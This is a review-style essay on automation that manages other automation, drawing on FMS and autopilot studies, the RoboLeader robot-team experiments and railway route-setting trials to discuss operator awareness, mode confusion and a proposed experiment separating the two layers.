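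An executing layer may also be unable to follow its target, or designed to relax it. In the design that Eraslan and colleagues tested, the autopilot relaxes its reference model when an actuator reaches its limits, so it tracks a less demanding response than the one commanded. They measure an actuator's reserve as 1 − |u|/uₘₐₓ, where u is the actuator's current output and uₘₐₓ is its maximum. An elevator using 15 of its 20 degrees has a reserve of 0.25. In the two-layer formula, C₂ receives the state and the mode but not this reserve. Unless the executing layer reports it in some other way, the managing layer can keep sending targets that the aircraft can barely meet.

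The lowest layer may even have the final authority, although the word "management" suggests that the managing layer is in charge. The National Research Council points out that pilots of the A320 cannot override its limits on extreme manoeuvres except by turning off certain flight control computers. If an FMS on an A320 sent a target that would take the aircraft beyond those limits, the flight control computers would prevail. On the MD-11, the crew can override the corresponding limits.

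Sometimes the executing layer drops out altogether. Eraslan and colleagues criticise current autopilots for disengaging when they become ineffective, which may return control to the pilot at the worst possible time. The pilot then determines u, while the FMS may still be calculating r₁. If the autopilot has no managing layer, no automation is left to produce targets after it disengages. A defender of the control argument can describe the reversion to the pilot as one more internal mode of a single controller. That description is consistent, but it has to treat more and more of the system's behaviour as exceptions.

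The mode control panel poses a more serious problem. *Automatic Flight*, a reference article on large aircraft, distinguishes strategic operation, in which the pilots program the FMS, from tactical operation, in which they use the panel. In the formula, a pilot using the panel replaces the target from C₂ with their own value, so that r₁ = p. The single controller can still describe this if it takes p as an additional input, but the substitution removed r₁ from the equation, and r₁ is what the pilot can see and replace here. A pilot who needs to turn left has to choose between changing the plan in the FMS and setting a heading on the panel.

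The hardware does not determine whether automation that manages other automation is a special case of control or advisory automation. Walter explains that the flight management computer can be a standalone unit or a function within a shared electronics cabinet. If a manufacturer moved the flight management and autopilot software into the same cabinet without changing the panel or displays, the pilot would have the same choices.

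Responsibility is sometimes easier to trace through two layers than through one. If the aircraft recorded the target r₁, investigators could check whether it was reasonable given the plan, and then whether the action was reasonable given the target. A single controller of the same complexity might leave no such intermediate record. Responsibility is hard to trace when each layer worked as designed but the combination was wrong, for instance because the target suited a mode that was no longer active. If the layers came from separate suppliers, each supplier could then show that its own system had met its specification.

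*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning people from active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the result. Under the term "alienation", Sheridan lists ways automation can separate people from their work, including the diffusion and abandonment of responsibility. Both points concern automation in general. Adding a layer of automation to manage other automation could plausibly make the problem worse, but neither point establishes that it does.

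The control argument is mathematically correct, because two connected layers can always be described as one controller if the description includes enough memory and inputs. This does not mean that operators can treat them as one. The distinction matters to operators when they can see or change what passes between the layers, though this conclusion rests on analysis rather than experimental evidence. A householder with a sealed heating unit that contains a timer and a thermostat but has only one dial can treat it as a single controller. If the unit shows the timer's target and has a button to override it, the householder has to know which of the two settings is in force.

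A hidden link can also cause trouble. If the timer in the sealed unit is wrong, the house will be cold at the wrong hours and the householder will be unable to find out why. The distinction is then little use to the householder, but it matters a lot to the designer, who can decide whether to show the target.

### Which findings about ordinary automation carry over

Findings that depend on the operator's distance from the work should apply best to automation that manages other automation. The FAA's human factors design standard requires designers to give users an active role at every level of automation, because people cannot stay aware of a system passively. It warns that less involvement may slow users' responses in an emergency and, over time, erode their knowledge and skills. A pilot who supervises an FMS is at least as far from the controls as one who supervises only an autopilot, so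 there is no obvious reason for these effects to disappear. They could well be larger with a second layer of automation, but the standard does not estimate them separately for that case.

Research on autonomy and observability also seems to apply. The National Research Council draws on work by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, researchers on cockpit automation, who describe autonomous automation as continuing with many operations after an early input from the operator. Such automation responds to sensors and other computers as well as to people, which may make it harder to observe. An autopilot that takes its targets from an FMS fits this description closely, since the pilot may have entered the relevant part of the plan an hour before the aircraft turns.

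Other findings apply to only part of the system. Research on how people respond to computer advice applies to a pilot who follows the flight director, or who must approve a change before the FMS makes it (management by consent). Billings warns that such approval could become perfunctory, a familiar worry about advice. This research has little bearing on how the autopilot responds to a target. Results on control-loop stability do apply to that response, but only while the layers are connected and the modes stay the same.

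Measurements of takeover time need more care. The result of an experiment that measures how long people take to resume manual control from an autopilot applies to a pilot who disconnects the autopilot. It does not include the extra time a pilot would need to find a mistake in the flight plan, or to decide whether it is best to change the plan, use the panel or fly manually.

In his later book, *Aviation Automation*, Billings identifies complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity as the main problems of automation in aircraft. An analyst can assess the complexity of a single device, and to some extent its autonomy and opacity, but coupling is a relation between parts. Treating the FMS and the autopilot as one controller therefore means missing the coupling between them, even if every measurement of the combined system is accurate.

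The existing evidence is hard to sort in this way because much of it comes from aircraft that already had both layers. In his 1991 report, Billings cites observations that automation may reduce workload in cruise, when it is already low, and increase it during climbs and descents near airports, when it is already high. He leaves open whether this is inherent in automation or results from interfaces that are not simple enough. The National Research Council says most of what researchers have learned about these human factors came from studies of cockpit automation. A finding from a cockpit with an FMS may therefore combine the effects of the managing layer with those of the autopilot, the keyboard and the displays.

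## Why it has been little studied, and what the few direct experiments show

Researchers have studied cockpit automation for decades, and the flight management system (FMS) is one of its most studied parts. Gawron's review of research from 1970 to 2000 includes work by Vakil and Hansman, who counted the independent paths through the automated systems of four Boeing airliners, from the 727 to the 777. Some mode transitions were extremely complex by this measure, and the pilots they surveyed had trouble with the same ones. Gawron also quotes a 2013 list of weaknesses from the Flight Deck Automation Working Group. The list has separate entries for confusion about autopilot modes and for mistakes in programming and using the FMS, but none for the connection between the two systems.

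Management automation has therefore been neglected only in the narrower sense that few experiments have added or removed a managing layer while leaving the executing layer unchanged. This makes the effect of the managing layer hard to isolate.

Even the narrower claim is a judgement, not based on a count of papers. The relevant papers would be hard to count because the systems in the nearest experiments were called an "intelligent agent" and a "high level of automation", and a search for Billings's term could easily miss both.

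Robot supervision also has a substantial literature. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) surveyed it for the US Army, and a related article by the same researchers, reprinted in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013), lists more than 140 references. A common question is how many robots one person can handle. *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) quotes an estimate that the benefit of adding robots levels off between four and "9+". But going from four robots to eight only adds more executing systems side by side, without putting a layer above them.

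### Why direct experiments are rare

One explanation is that the usual ways of classifying automation, by stage or by level, do not count layers. In railway signalling, for example, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (*Impact of Automation*) preferred the four-stage model to Billings's 1991 scheme because it let them rate each stage separately. The model suited their purpose, but it hid the layers.

In British signalling, a system called the interlocking prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes, such as one that would send a second train into an occupied section of track. Above it, another system may choose the routes. Balfe and colleagues rate the interlocking as a low level of decision support and the route-setting system as a high level. A reader could take the two systems for weaker and stronger versions of the same thing, although the route-setting system sends requests to the interlocking.

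Classification can explain why the category is hard to find in the literature, but not why experiments are scarce, since Balfe and colleagues used the four-stage model and still ran one of the best comparisons available.

Laboratory tasks are probably a bigger obstacle. Balfe and colleagues say that most experiments on levels of automation use simple tasks and inexperienced participants, which makes the automation easy to vary. Such tasks often have only one automated layer. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) even had a person play the part of the automation. This operator used a joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target. The participant, acting as supervisor, watched three moving targets and pressed a key to show which one the cursor was following.

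The participant never had to judge whether the target was the right one, as a supervisor of two layers would have to do. The task is a good test of whether people can see what an executing layer is doing, but it does not test whether they can judge if the layer should be doing it.

Real systems have both layers, and researchers can rarely remove one of them. An airline will not take the flight management system out of half its fleet for an experiment. Comparing older aircraft with newer ones doesn't isolate the system's effect, because manufacturers changed much else too.

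Trained operators are also scarce. Balfe and colleagues wanted expert signallers but found them extremely difficult to recruit because the signal box was short of staff, and they ended up with six. Researchers can also learn from experts by watching them at work. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson did this in *Understanding is key*, for 90 minutes at a time in four signalling centres. Observation can show how people use a managing layer, but not what they would have done without it.

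Funding may be another reason, though this is a guess. A manufacturer that has already decided to install an FMS wants to know how to design the screen and train the crew. It may see the question of whether the management layer itself causes the difficulty as too academic to pay for.

### A team of robots with and without a leader

The RoboLeader experiments come closest to a direct test. RoboLeader is a software agent that plans routes for a team of ground robots, which were simulated in these studies. In the first experiment, by Chen and colleagues, the robots followed planned routes through a town while the operator watched their video for armed insurgents and roadside bombs. Occasionally, an event made a route unsuitable.

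If an area became blocked or hostile, RoboLeader identified the routes that passed through it. It picked a point on either side of the area, calculated a detour that stayed close to the edge, and joined the detour to the rest of the original route. If an area suddenly became a priority, RoboLeader selected robots to send there and planned their routes back to their original destinations. It built detours one intersection at a time, always choosing the neighbouring intersection nearest to the destination in a straight line.

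RoboLeader passes the three tests for management automation. Its routes go to robots that can follow them without a person driving, each route is a task, and RoboLeader cannot move anything if the robots are off. The operator had to accept or modify its plans, so this was management by consent. Operators without RoboLeader had the same robots but had to notice each event and change the routes themselves, so the researchers changed only who managed the robots.

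Thirty people from the Orlando area took part, after about an hour of training. Half had RoboLeader, and everyone did one mission with four robots and another with eight. Each mission had ten insurgents, ten bombs and six events that required a new route. Five times per mission, the screen went blank and the participant answered a question about the situation.

| Average result | 4 robots, no RoboLeader | 4 robots, RoboLeader | 8 robots, no RoboLeader | 8 robots, RoboLeader |
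|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found | 6.7 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found | 8.3 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Situational awareness score | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Workload rating | 67 | 61 | 71 | 67 |

RoboLeader made no statistically significant difference to any of these measures, but it did shorten missions by a significant 13 per cent, from an average of 23.77 minutes to 20.68. Doubling the number of robots had a much clearer effect. Participants found fewer targets, knew less about the situation and felt busier.

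Chen and colleagues conclude that RoboLeader did not leave operators "out of the loop", meaning having lost track of what the automation is doing. The data do not support so strong a conclusion. With eight robots, the 95 per cent confidence interval for RoboLeader's effect on awareness scores runs from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 0.7. This is a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, and it ignores the researchers' adjustments for individual ability. Going from four robots to eight lowered awareness scores by about one point. RoboLeader could have reduced awareness by as much as doubling the team did, and an experiment of this size could easily have missed it.

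The questions were also mostly about the robots, such as which areas they had searched or which robot was closest to a given place. An operator could answer these correctly without knowing why RoboLeader had chosen a route or what would make it choose another. That knowledge is the more interesting kind of awareness to study in operators supervising a managing layer, but the experiment provides little evidence about it.

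One result does suggest that people watched the video less closely. Participants had to click on a small video image to enlarge it and identify targets, and those with RoboLeader clicked significantly less often. Chen and colleagues call this complacency. Shorter missions may account for some of the difference, and the number of clicks was not significantly correlated with the number of targets found. Still, it's a little worrying that people who had help with routes spent less effort on the video, because RoboLeader had no role in finding targets.

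### When the leader makes mistakes

RoboLeader's advice was reliable in the first experiment. Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, used a team of four robots and deliberately made the advice unreliable. For some participants RoboLeader was prone to false alarms, recommending unnecessary changes, and for others it was prone to misses, failing to recommend necessary ones. Its reliability was either 60 or 90 per cent.

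The type of mistake RoboLeader made affected how well participants found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. Its mistakes about routes affected how well they found targets even though it gave no help with that task. This is probably because finding targets and editing routes both require the operator's attention to scan the screen.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory volume reprints a 2012 article by Chen and Barnes that covers both a perfectly reliable RoboLeader and an unreliable one. The part on the unreliable RoboLeader matches the 2011 paper so closely in design and findings that it would be unwise to count the two as independent evidence.

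The researchers introduced mistakes only in the managing layer, and did not compare these with a case where a robot ignored a correct route. One can conclude that the kind of error a managing layer makes is important, but not that its errors are harder to handle than errors in the layers below.

### Moving one function at a time

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, gave RoboLeader a different job. Another thirty people each supervised a convoy made up of their own crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft. They had to keep the vehicles properly spaced, change the route when necessary, and watch for armed people and vehicles all around them. Each participant did this in three ways:

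- by hand, pausing and restarting vehicles to keep their spacing
- with automatic spacing
- with automatic spacing and a RoboLeader that also proposed new routes for approval

Wright and colleagues treat these as three levels of RoboLeader's autonomy, but they may not all involve the same layer. According to the report, the automatic spacing depended on the vehicles' own algorithms for following a leader, so adding it looks more like an improvement to the executing layer. The route proposals are a clearer case of management. The comparison between the last two conditions is therefore better evidence about the managing layer than the comparison with manual control.

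More automation improved performance and reduced workload overall. But participants with high spatial ability, as measured by a test of orientation, did worse at the highest level of automation, while those with low spatial ability continued to improve. RoboLeader also raised the low-ability group's situational awareness almost to that of the high-ability group. Only participants who reported good control of their attention benefited from more automation.

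If these differences are real, a managing layer may help people who find route planning difficult and hinder people who are good at it. But the findings need to be replicated. The researchers split thirty people into high and low groups on several measures, which left only about 15 people in each group and made it more likely that some differences would appear by chance.

Wright and colleagues also write that RoboLeader reduced operators' workload in earlier experiments. In the first experiment, the reduction was not statistically significant.

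### Route setting on the railway

Balfe and colleagues' rail experiment has the opposite strengths. It had only six participants, but all of them had at least five years' experience in the signal box, and they used a training simulator that works in the same way as their real workstations. The researchers compared three ways of choosing routes:

- In manual operation, the signaller selected every route.
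- With auto-routes, the signaller set up fixed paths, and the system sent each arriving train along them until the signaller cancelled the path.
- With automatic route setting, the system used the timetable to choose each train's route and to decide between trains that were in conflict.

Every condition included the interlocking and the automatic movement of points and signals. A route request gives this equipment a task, which is to check that the route is safe and then set it. The experiment therefore compared having no managing layer, a very simple one and a sophisticated one above the same executing layer.

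Each signaller worked for 30 minutes under each arrangement. After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored their performance against the timetable.

| Average result | Manual | Auto-routes | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
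| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Performance score | 75.2% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Standard deviation of the score | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Time spent leaning back and watching | 22 s | 236 s | 365 s |
| Time spent placing reminders | 2.0 s | 2.9 s | 13.8 s |

Automatic route setting gave the lowest workload, even after the closure, and the most consistent performance. But its advantage over auto-routes in the performance score was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. Auto-routes, a simple managing layer, therefore provided much of the benefit.

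The closure more than doubled workload with automatic route setting but raised it by only about a quarter in manual operation. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers had to make a mental effort to get involved again and regain awareness of the situation. That's plausible, but they did not measure situational awareness, because no validated method existed for signalling. A simpler explanation is that the signallers using automation had been setting few routes by hand and suddenly had to route trains around the platform, whereas the manual group had been setting routes all along.

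A reminder is a marker that a signaller places on a signal or other equipment on the screen to prevent its use. Reminders are mainly for safety, and the closed platform required them under all three arrangements, but signallers spent several times longer placing them when automatic route setting was on. Balfe and colleagues explain that signallers also use reminders to control the automation, even when there is no safety concern. If the system is about to choose a route the signaller doesn't want, the signaller can block a signal on that route.

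Signallers steered the managing layer by restricting what the executing layer could do, an option that an operator of a single automated layer would not have. The workaround was clever, but it suggests that telling the system directly what to do was harder than it should have been. The same team's earlier interviews and observations are consistent with this. Automatic route setting had reduced signallers' physical work, but may have added mental work because they had to anticipate the system's decisions. Its complexity also limited how well they could understand it.

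A closed platform is a change in outside conditions rather than a fault in either layer. The route-setting algorithms could not be relied on to handle it, and the researchers had no measure of how often the system chose badly. Like the RoboLeader studies, the experiment shows that a managing layer can reduce work and improve results. It doesn't show what happens when one layer fails and the operator has to find out which.

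### An experiment that would separate the layers

A two-by-two experiment could do this by varying whether there is a managing layer and which layer fails. The obvious difficulty is that a managing layer cannot fail if it isn't there. But its job still has to be done by someone, so a person can make the equivalent mistake. The RoboLeader simulation would suit this design, with a robot that enters a street marked as hostile:

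| | The assigned route is wrong | The robot leaves a correct route |
|---|---|---|
| Agent assigns routes | The agent's route runs through the hostile street | The agent's route avoids the street, but the robot turns into it |
| Participant assigns routes | The participant's written orders contain a route through the street | The participant enters a correct route, but the robot turns into the street |

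The robot made the same wrong turn at the same moment in all four cases, so that no failure was easier to see on the video than another. Participants could tell the cases apart by comparing the robot's position with its assigned route, and the route with the map of hostile areas.

The agent would have to send its routes without asking for approval, because otherwise the experiment would partly measure how carefully people check advice. Participants who enter routes themselves would also be busier, so those with an agent should get unrelated typing. They would still miss the chance to spot a bad route while entering it, but losing that chance is part of the effect of a managing layer, so the experiment should include it.

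The main measure would be how long a participant takes to make the right correction, which means replacing a bad route or stopping a disobedient robot. Let A be the average time when the agent assigns routes and P the average time when the participant does, with u for a failure in the upper layer (a wrong route) and l for one in the lower layer (a wayward robot). The effect of interest is:

D = (Aᵤ − Pᵤ) − (Aₗ − Pₗ)

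Suppose an agent raises the average correction time from 20 to 35 seconds for wrong routes, and from 15 to 20 seconds for wayward robots. D is then 15 − 5 = 10 seconds. A positive D would mean that the managing layer makes its own failures especially hard to correct. If the agent slowed both corrections equally, D would be zero, and the operator's greater distance from the work could explain the delay without a special theory of management automation. If the agent slowed neither, the concern would look exaggerated, at least for this task.

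Correction times alone would not show why people were slow. Before the failure, the researchers could blank the screen and ask which route each robot had been given and what would change that route. They could also measure how accurately and quickly a supervisor identifies the target that the controller is following, as Gilbert and colleagues did. The ten participants in that study were right about 87 per cent of the time from the screen alone, with a delay of about 0.6 seconds. The measure is practical, but a task that easy would leave little room for improvement.

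The experiment would need many more people than any of those described here. Each participant should face only one failure, because nobody is surprised by the second. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting D at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people in each of the four groups is roughly:

n = 31/d²

Here d is D divided by the standard deviation of the correction times. An effect of one standard deviation would require about 31 people per group, or 124 in total. An effect half that size would require about 500 people in total. No signal box has that many experts, so the experiment would have to start with people who had an hour's training, and a smaller study would have to test whether professionals respond the same way.

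## What the operator has to know about each layer

For a flight crew with an FMS and an autopilot, situational awareness covers five items, and the cockpit shows them in different places.

| Item | Example in a descent | Where the pilot finds it |
|---|---|---|
| State of the process | Altitude, speed, position, rate of descent | Primary flight display and map |
| Executing layer's mode | Whether the elevator is holding the speed or the path | Flight mode annunciator |
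| Managing layer's current target | The path, and the next speed and altitude | Partly on the displays, partly on the keyboard unit's pages |
| Reason for that target | An altitude constraint, or a forecast wind | The keyboard unit's pages, or the pilot's memory |
| Event that will change the target or mode | Reaching the top of descent, or a speed limit | Armed modes on the annunciator, or the pilot's knowledge of the system |

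A pilot who has only an autopilot needs the same five items but gets two of them with almost no effort. A pilot who has just set a heading of 240 degrees knows the target and the reason for it. An FMS takes its targets from a plan that the pilot may have entered an hour ago, that the other pilot may have changed since, or that came mostly from the airline's database, so the pilot has to look up or remember the target and the reason.

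Earl Wiener, a researcher on cockpit automation, called three questions the most common in computerised cockpits: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods (1993) repeat these questions in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a NASA report that brings together several of their studies, and add a fourth: "how in the world did we get into that mode?" With two layers of automation, "it" could refer to either one. The autopilot may be doing just what its mode requires while the FMS supplies a target that makes no sense to the crew.

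### A descent with an unforecast tailwind

Suppose an aircraft is at 35,000 feet and has to cross a point at 10,000 feet. A 3-degree descent path loses about 318 feet per nautical mile, so the descent has to start about 79 nautical miles before the point. At an average ground speed of 400 knots, the aircraft covers that distance in 11.8 minutes and has to descend at about 2,120 feet per minute.

Now add a 40-knot tailwind that the forecast did not include and that lasts all the way down. The ground speed is 440 knots, and the aircraft reaches the point after only 10.7 minutes. If it is still descending at 2,120 feet per minute, it has lost about 22,700 feet instead of 25,000. The error is:

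25,000 × 40/440 ≈ 2,300 feet

The aircraft crosses the point at about 12,300 feet and reaches 10,000 feet nearly 8 miles too late. The error grows by only about 29 feet per mile. Ten miles into the descent, the aircraft is less than 300 feet too high, which a pilot could easily attribute to a gust.

This calculation assumes that nothing corrects the rate of descent. The executing layer's mode determines whether anything does. For simplicity, suppose that the FMS keeps the path it computed before the descent, and that in still air, with the engines at idle, the aircraft would have held a steady airspeed of 400 knots on that path.

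| | Elevator holds the path | Elevator holds the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Target from the FMS | The original path over the ground | The original speed |
| Autopilot's response | Lowers the nose and descends at about 2,330 feet per minute | None, because the airspeed is correct |
| Effect | The aircraft stays on the path but accelerates | The aircraft holds its speed but drifts above the path |
| What the pilot sees | Path indicator centred, speed above its target | Speed on target, path indicator showing the aircraft high |

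The aircraft accelerates in the first case because it must descend more steeply through the air, at about 3.3 degrees instead of 3.0, to stay on a path fixed to the ground. The extra pull of gravity along the flight path adds about 6 knots per minute at first. The aircraft gains speed more slowly as drag builds up, or when the pilot extends the speedbrakes (wing panels that add drag).

The same tailwind can appear as "too fast" in one mode and "too high" in another. A pilot who knows the mode can tell that these are the same problem. A pilot who also knows the reason for the target, here a path based on a forecast that didn't include the tailwind, can expect the problem to last as long as the wind does.

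A third possibility is that the pilot has selected a vertical speed of about 2,100 feet per minute on the panel. The autopilot then holds that rate, and the aircraft again arrives about 2,300 feet high. The FMS still has a path that the pilot can look at, but the autopilot is no longer following it.

A Boeing 737-300 pilot reported an incident to Sarter and Woods in which the crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They did not change the cruise altitude in the FMS. The autopilot, the autothrottle and the vertical navigation mode (VNAV), in which the autopilot follows the FMS's vertical profile, were all engaged. Because the FMS still had 31,000 feet as the cruise altitude, the aircraft did not start down when it reached the top of descent shown on the display.

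The crew were past the top of descent by the time they had worked out why, and the airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent, the FMS used a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the path. The descent set off an alert at air traffic control, and the airspeed rose to its maximum limit. The crew had engaged the right modes and could see their altitude and speed, but they did not realise that the old cruise altitude would stop the descent from beginning.

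### How a mode changes without a command

In the earlier equation for the executing layer's next mode, m₁′ = M(x, r₁, m₁, p), the pilot directly controls only p, the panel settings. An indirect mode change happens when a change in x (the aircraft's state) or r₁ (the target) triggers a new mode while p stays the same.

On the 737-300, a climb that is too steep can cause one. Suppose a pilot selects a climb of 3,000 feet per minute in vertical speed mode:

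1. The elevator holds the rate of climb, and the autothrottle holds the airspeed.
2. As the air gets thinner, the engines produce less thrust, until the autothrottle has no more to add.
3. The elevator still holds the rate of climb, so the airspeed falls.
4. The airspeed leaves its permitted range, and the system switches to level change mode.
5. The elevator now holds the airspeed. It lowers the nose, and the rate of climb drops sharply.

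The pilot has done nothing since the first step. The change protects the aircraft from flying too slowly, so it isn't a malfunction. But a pilot who expects the aircraft to keep climbing at 3,000 feet per minute may miss an altitude restriction.

The thrust levers may give an early clue. *User Centered Design (VII)* (Xu, 2021), a review of human factors in cockpits, notes that the levers move during automatic flight on Boeing aircraft but stay still on Airbus aircraft.

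Other indirect changes happen because the aircraft has reached its target. An aircraft that levels off at its selected altitude goes into altitude hold mode. If the pilot then selects a higher altitude, the aircraft stays at its current altitude until the pilot engages a climb mode again. Sarter and Woods saw trainee crews lose track of this.

Some changes fall between direct and indirect. On the Airbus A320, open descent is a mode in which the engines go to idle, the elevator holds the speed, and the aircraft ignores altitude constraints in the flight plan. The pilot can select it by choosing a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. But if the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target altitude and already levelling off, choosing a lower altitude activates open descent without the pull, so the pilot can enter the mode without asking for it. Sarter and Woods believe that this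 route into the mode contributed to a crash at Bangalore.

A managing layer can also change a target when the operator has given no new command. On the 737-300, the FMS stored the cruise speed and the descent speed on separate pages. If a pilot slows down in cruise and changes only the cruise page, the aircraft flies at the new speed until the top of descent, then accelerates to the old descent speed when the pilot expects it to slow down. Nine reports to Sarter and Woods described this general kind of failure, in which an entry on one page did not carry over to a related page.

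An annunciator would not have helped much here, because it would correctly show that the aircraft had entered a descent mode, but the pilot's surprise came from a speed stored on another page. That speed is also harder to recall than a knob turned a few seconds ago.

### What pilots reported

Sarter and Woods sent their survey to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. They asked pilots to describe specific incidents in which the FMS had surprised them and to rate general statements. 45 per cent of the pilots agreed that the FMS still had modes and features they did not understand. Experience appeared to help, since 67 per cent of pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed with the statement, compared with 28 per cent of those with fewer hours.

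The incidents are more informative, and many of them fit the five items:

- Ten reports described difficulty keeping track of which target values were active. A major cause was the interaction between values on the panel and values in the keyboard unit.
- Twenty-five came from pilots who could not picture the vertical path that the FMS had calculated, and so could not always understand or anticipate what the aircraft did to follow it.
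- Nine concerned aircraft that did not begin their descent at the top of descent.
- Twenty-eight concerned mode changes without a command, most often the switch from vertical speed to level change.

Another 54 reports were about entering data. Many of these arose because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the FMS software, and an entry that worked in one could fail in another. Those reports had little to do with layers.

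The survey is good evidence that these problems occurred outside a laboratory, and the details show how they happened. But the counts cannot show how common each problem was in flight, because only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, each could describe more than one incident, and the question was specifically about surprises.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 over 15 simulator sessions. Trouble with data formats and finding the right page mostly disappeared after the first three stages of training. In the later stages, pilots still had difficulty with how the parts of the system worked together. They could often follow a procedure without being able to explain why it worked.

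In both studies, pilots treated the panel and the keyboard unit as two separate systems, and spoke of the panel as somewhere to "escape" to when the keyboard became too complicated. This distinction makes sense for pilots because a target set on the panel usually stays in force until they change it, while the FMS works through a sequence of targets by itself. Engineers would still call it a mistake, since the two are parts of one integrated system.

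### What pilots knew in the simulator

Sarter and Woods used the problems from the survey to design the experiment, a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had line experience on the aircraft, and the other six were about to finish this stage of their training. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the participant did. In quiet moments, the researchers asked participants what the automation would do next or how they would handle some other situation.

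Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering an altitude constraint. The pilots did much worse on the questions about how the automation worked. The table sorts some of these questions by the five items, which are not Sarter and Woods's own categories.

| Item | Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | How does the system hold the speed in a VNAV path descent? | 9 of 20 |
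| Mode | How does it hold the speed in a VNAV speed descent? | 8 of 20 |
| Target | Where does a VNAV path descent end? | 12 of 20 |
| Target | Where does a VNAV speed descent end? | 9 of 20 |
| Next event | Which main mode indications will appear during the takeoff roll? | 5 of 20 |
| Next event | At what height does the go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, become available? | 5 of 20 |

The questions about path descents matter most for the tailwind example. More than half of the pilots could not say how the system controlled speed in a path descent, so they might not have known whether the aircraft would end up fast or high. Not knowing about speed descents was less serious, because pilots rarely used them in American airspace.

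Some wrong answers could have been dangerous. For example, the researchers asked pilots how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. At that speed, the autothrottle is still moving the thrust levers towards takeoff power, and it will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back and lets go. Above 64 knots, it switches to a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot puts them.

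Sixteen of the 20 pilots described a procedure that left out disconnecting the autothrottle. Three of them realised their mistake when the researchers asked about that step directly. One of the four who answered correctly was following what he thought was standard procedure and did not know why the step was necessary.

These pilots misunderstood the autothrottle, which is part of the executing layer. A pilot without an FMS could make the same mistake. Much of the experiment is therefore evidence about modes in general, and it would be hard to justify attributing every wrong answer to the managing layer.

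The clearest evidence about the link between the layers is that seven pilots entered new targets but forgot to engage a mode that would use them, 11 times in all. Five of the seven were among the six trainees. In four cases, the pilot first used a panel mode to start the aircraft towards the new target, then entered the target in the keyboard unit but never switched the autopilot over to it, so the FMS had the right target but the autopilot was not following it. Sarter and Woods suggest that the distance between the keyboard and the buttons that engage the FMS's modes may have contributed.

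Eight pilots, five of them experienced, made a related mistake on the approach. They engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude on the panel, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

The researchers also switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its indications disappeared from the pilots' display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods report that 54 per cent could explain the consequences, and that 15 per cent knew how these would differ below 1,500 feet. These percentages fit a group of 13 better than a group of 20, so some pilots may not have completed this part.

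The experiment also had no comparison group with a simpler aircraft, and the pilots knew that the researchers were interested in the FMS. A pilot who gave an incomplete answer about aborting a takeoff might still, in a real one, notice the levers moving and hold them back.

Sarter and Woods criticise blank-screen tests of situational awareness, like the one in the RoboLeader experiment, because a question can remind people of what is important. The objection is fair. It also applies to some of the questions they asked pilots, though any hints in those questions would have made the pilots look better informed than they were.

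### Where pilots look

Knowledge of the automation also affects where a pilot looks. The annunciator changes rarely during cruise, so a pilot has no reason to stare at it. In busy phases it may change several times in quick succession, and Sarter and Woods point out that the pilot has to predict a change to look at the right moment. A pilot who does not expect a new mode is less likely to be looking when it appears.

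Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested this kind of monitoring in a study published in 2007. Twenty experienced pilots flew a one-hour scenario with difficult automation events in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements and actions, and tested their understanding of the automation.

The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at indications of what the automation was set to do. They frequently failed to check that a mode they had selected had actually engaged, and they missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at a new mode without working out what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed these problems partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding and partly to how little the cockpit showed about what the automation was doing.

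The pilots were therefore watching the first of the five items closely and neglecting the second. The uneven attention is not a fault in itself, since speed and altitude change constantly and matter more from moment to moment, but the missed changes are more worrying. One possible cause is complacency, which Bhana (2010) describes in *By the Book*, an article on airline procedures, as no longer supervising and monitoring the automation properly. But an attentive pilot who does not know that a change is due can miss it just as easily.

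Eye movements alone could not separate these explanations. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* notes that people can look at an indication without understanding it, and can be aware of something they have not looked at directly. It recommends adding measures such as control inputs and the pilots' own reports. The 2007 study is stronger than a pure eye-tracking study because it also recorded what the pilots did and tested what they knew.

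Later reviews broadly agree with these findings but are not always independent of them. Xu describes his own 2007 analysis, which combined a survey of more than 5,000 pilots, 105 incident reports, eye-tracking data from a 747-400 simulator, and interviews with pilots after their simulator flights. He concluded that pilots had the basic knowledge and skills but that some did not fully understand the automation. The simulator data came from the same line of research by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, so his analysis is only partly a new test of these findings.

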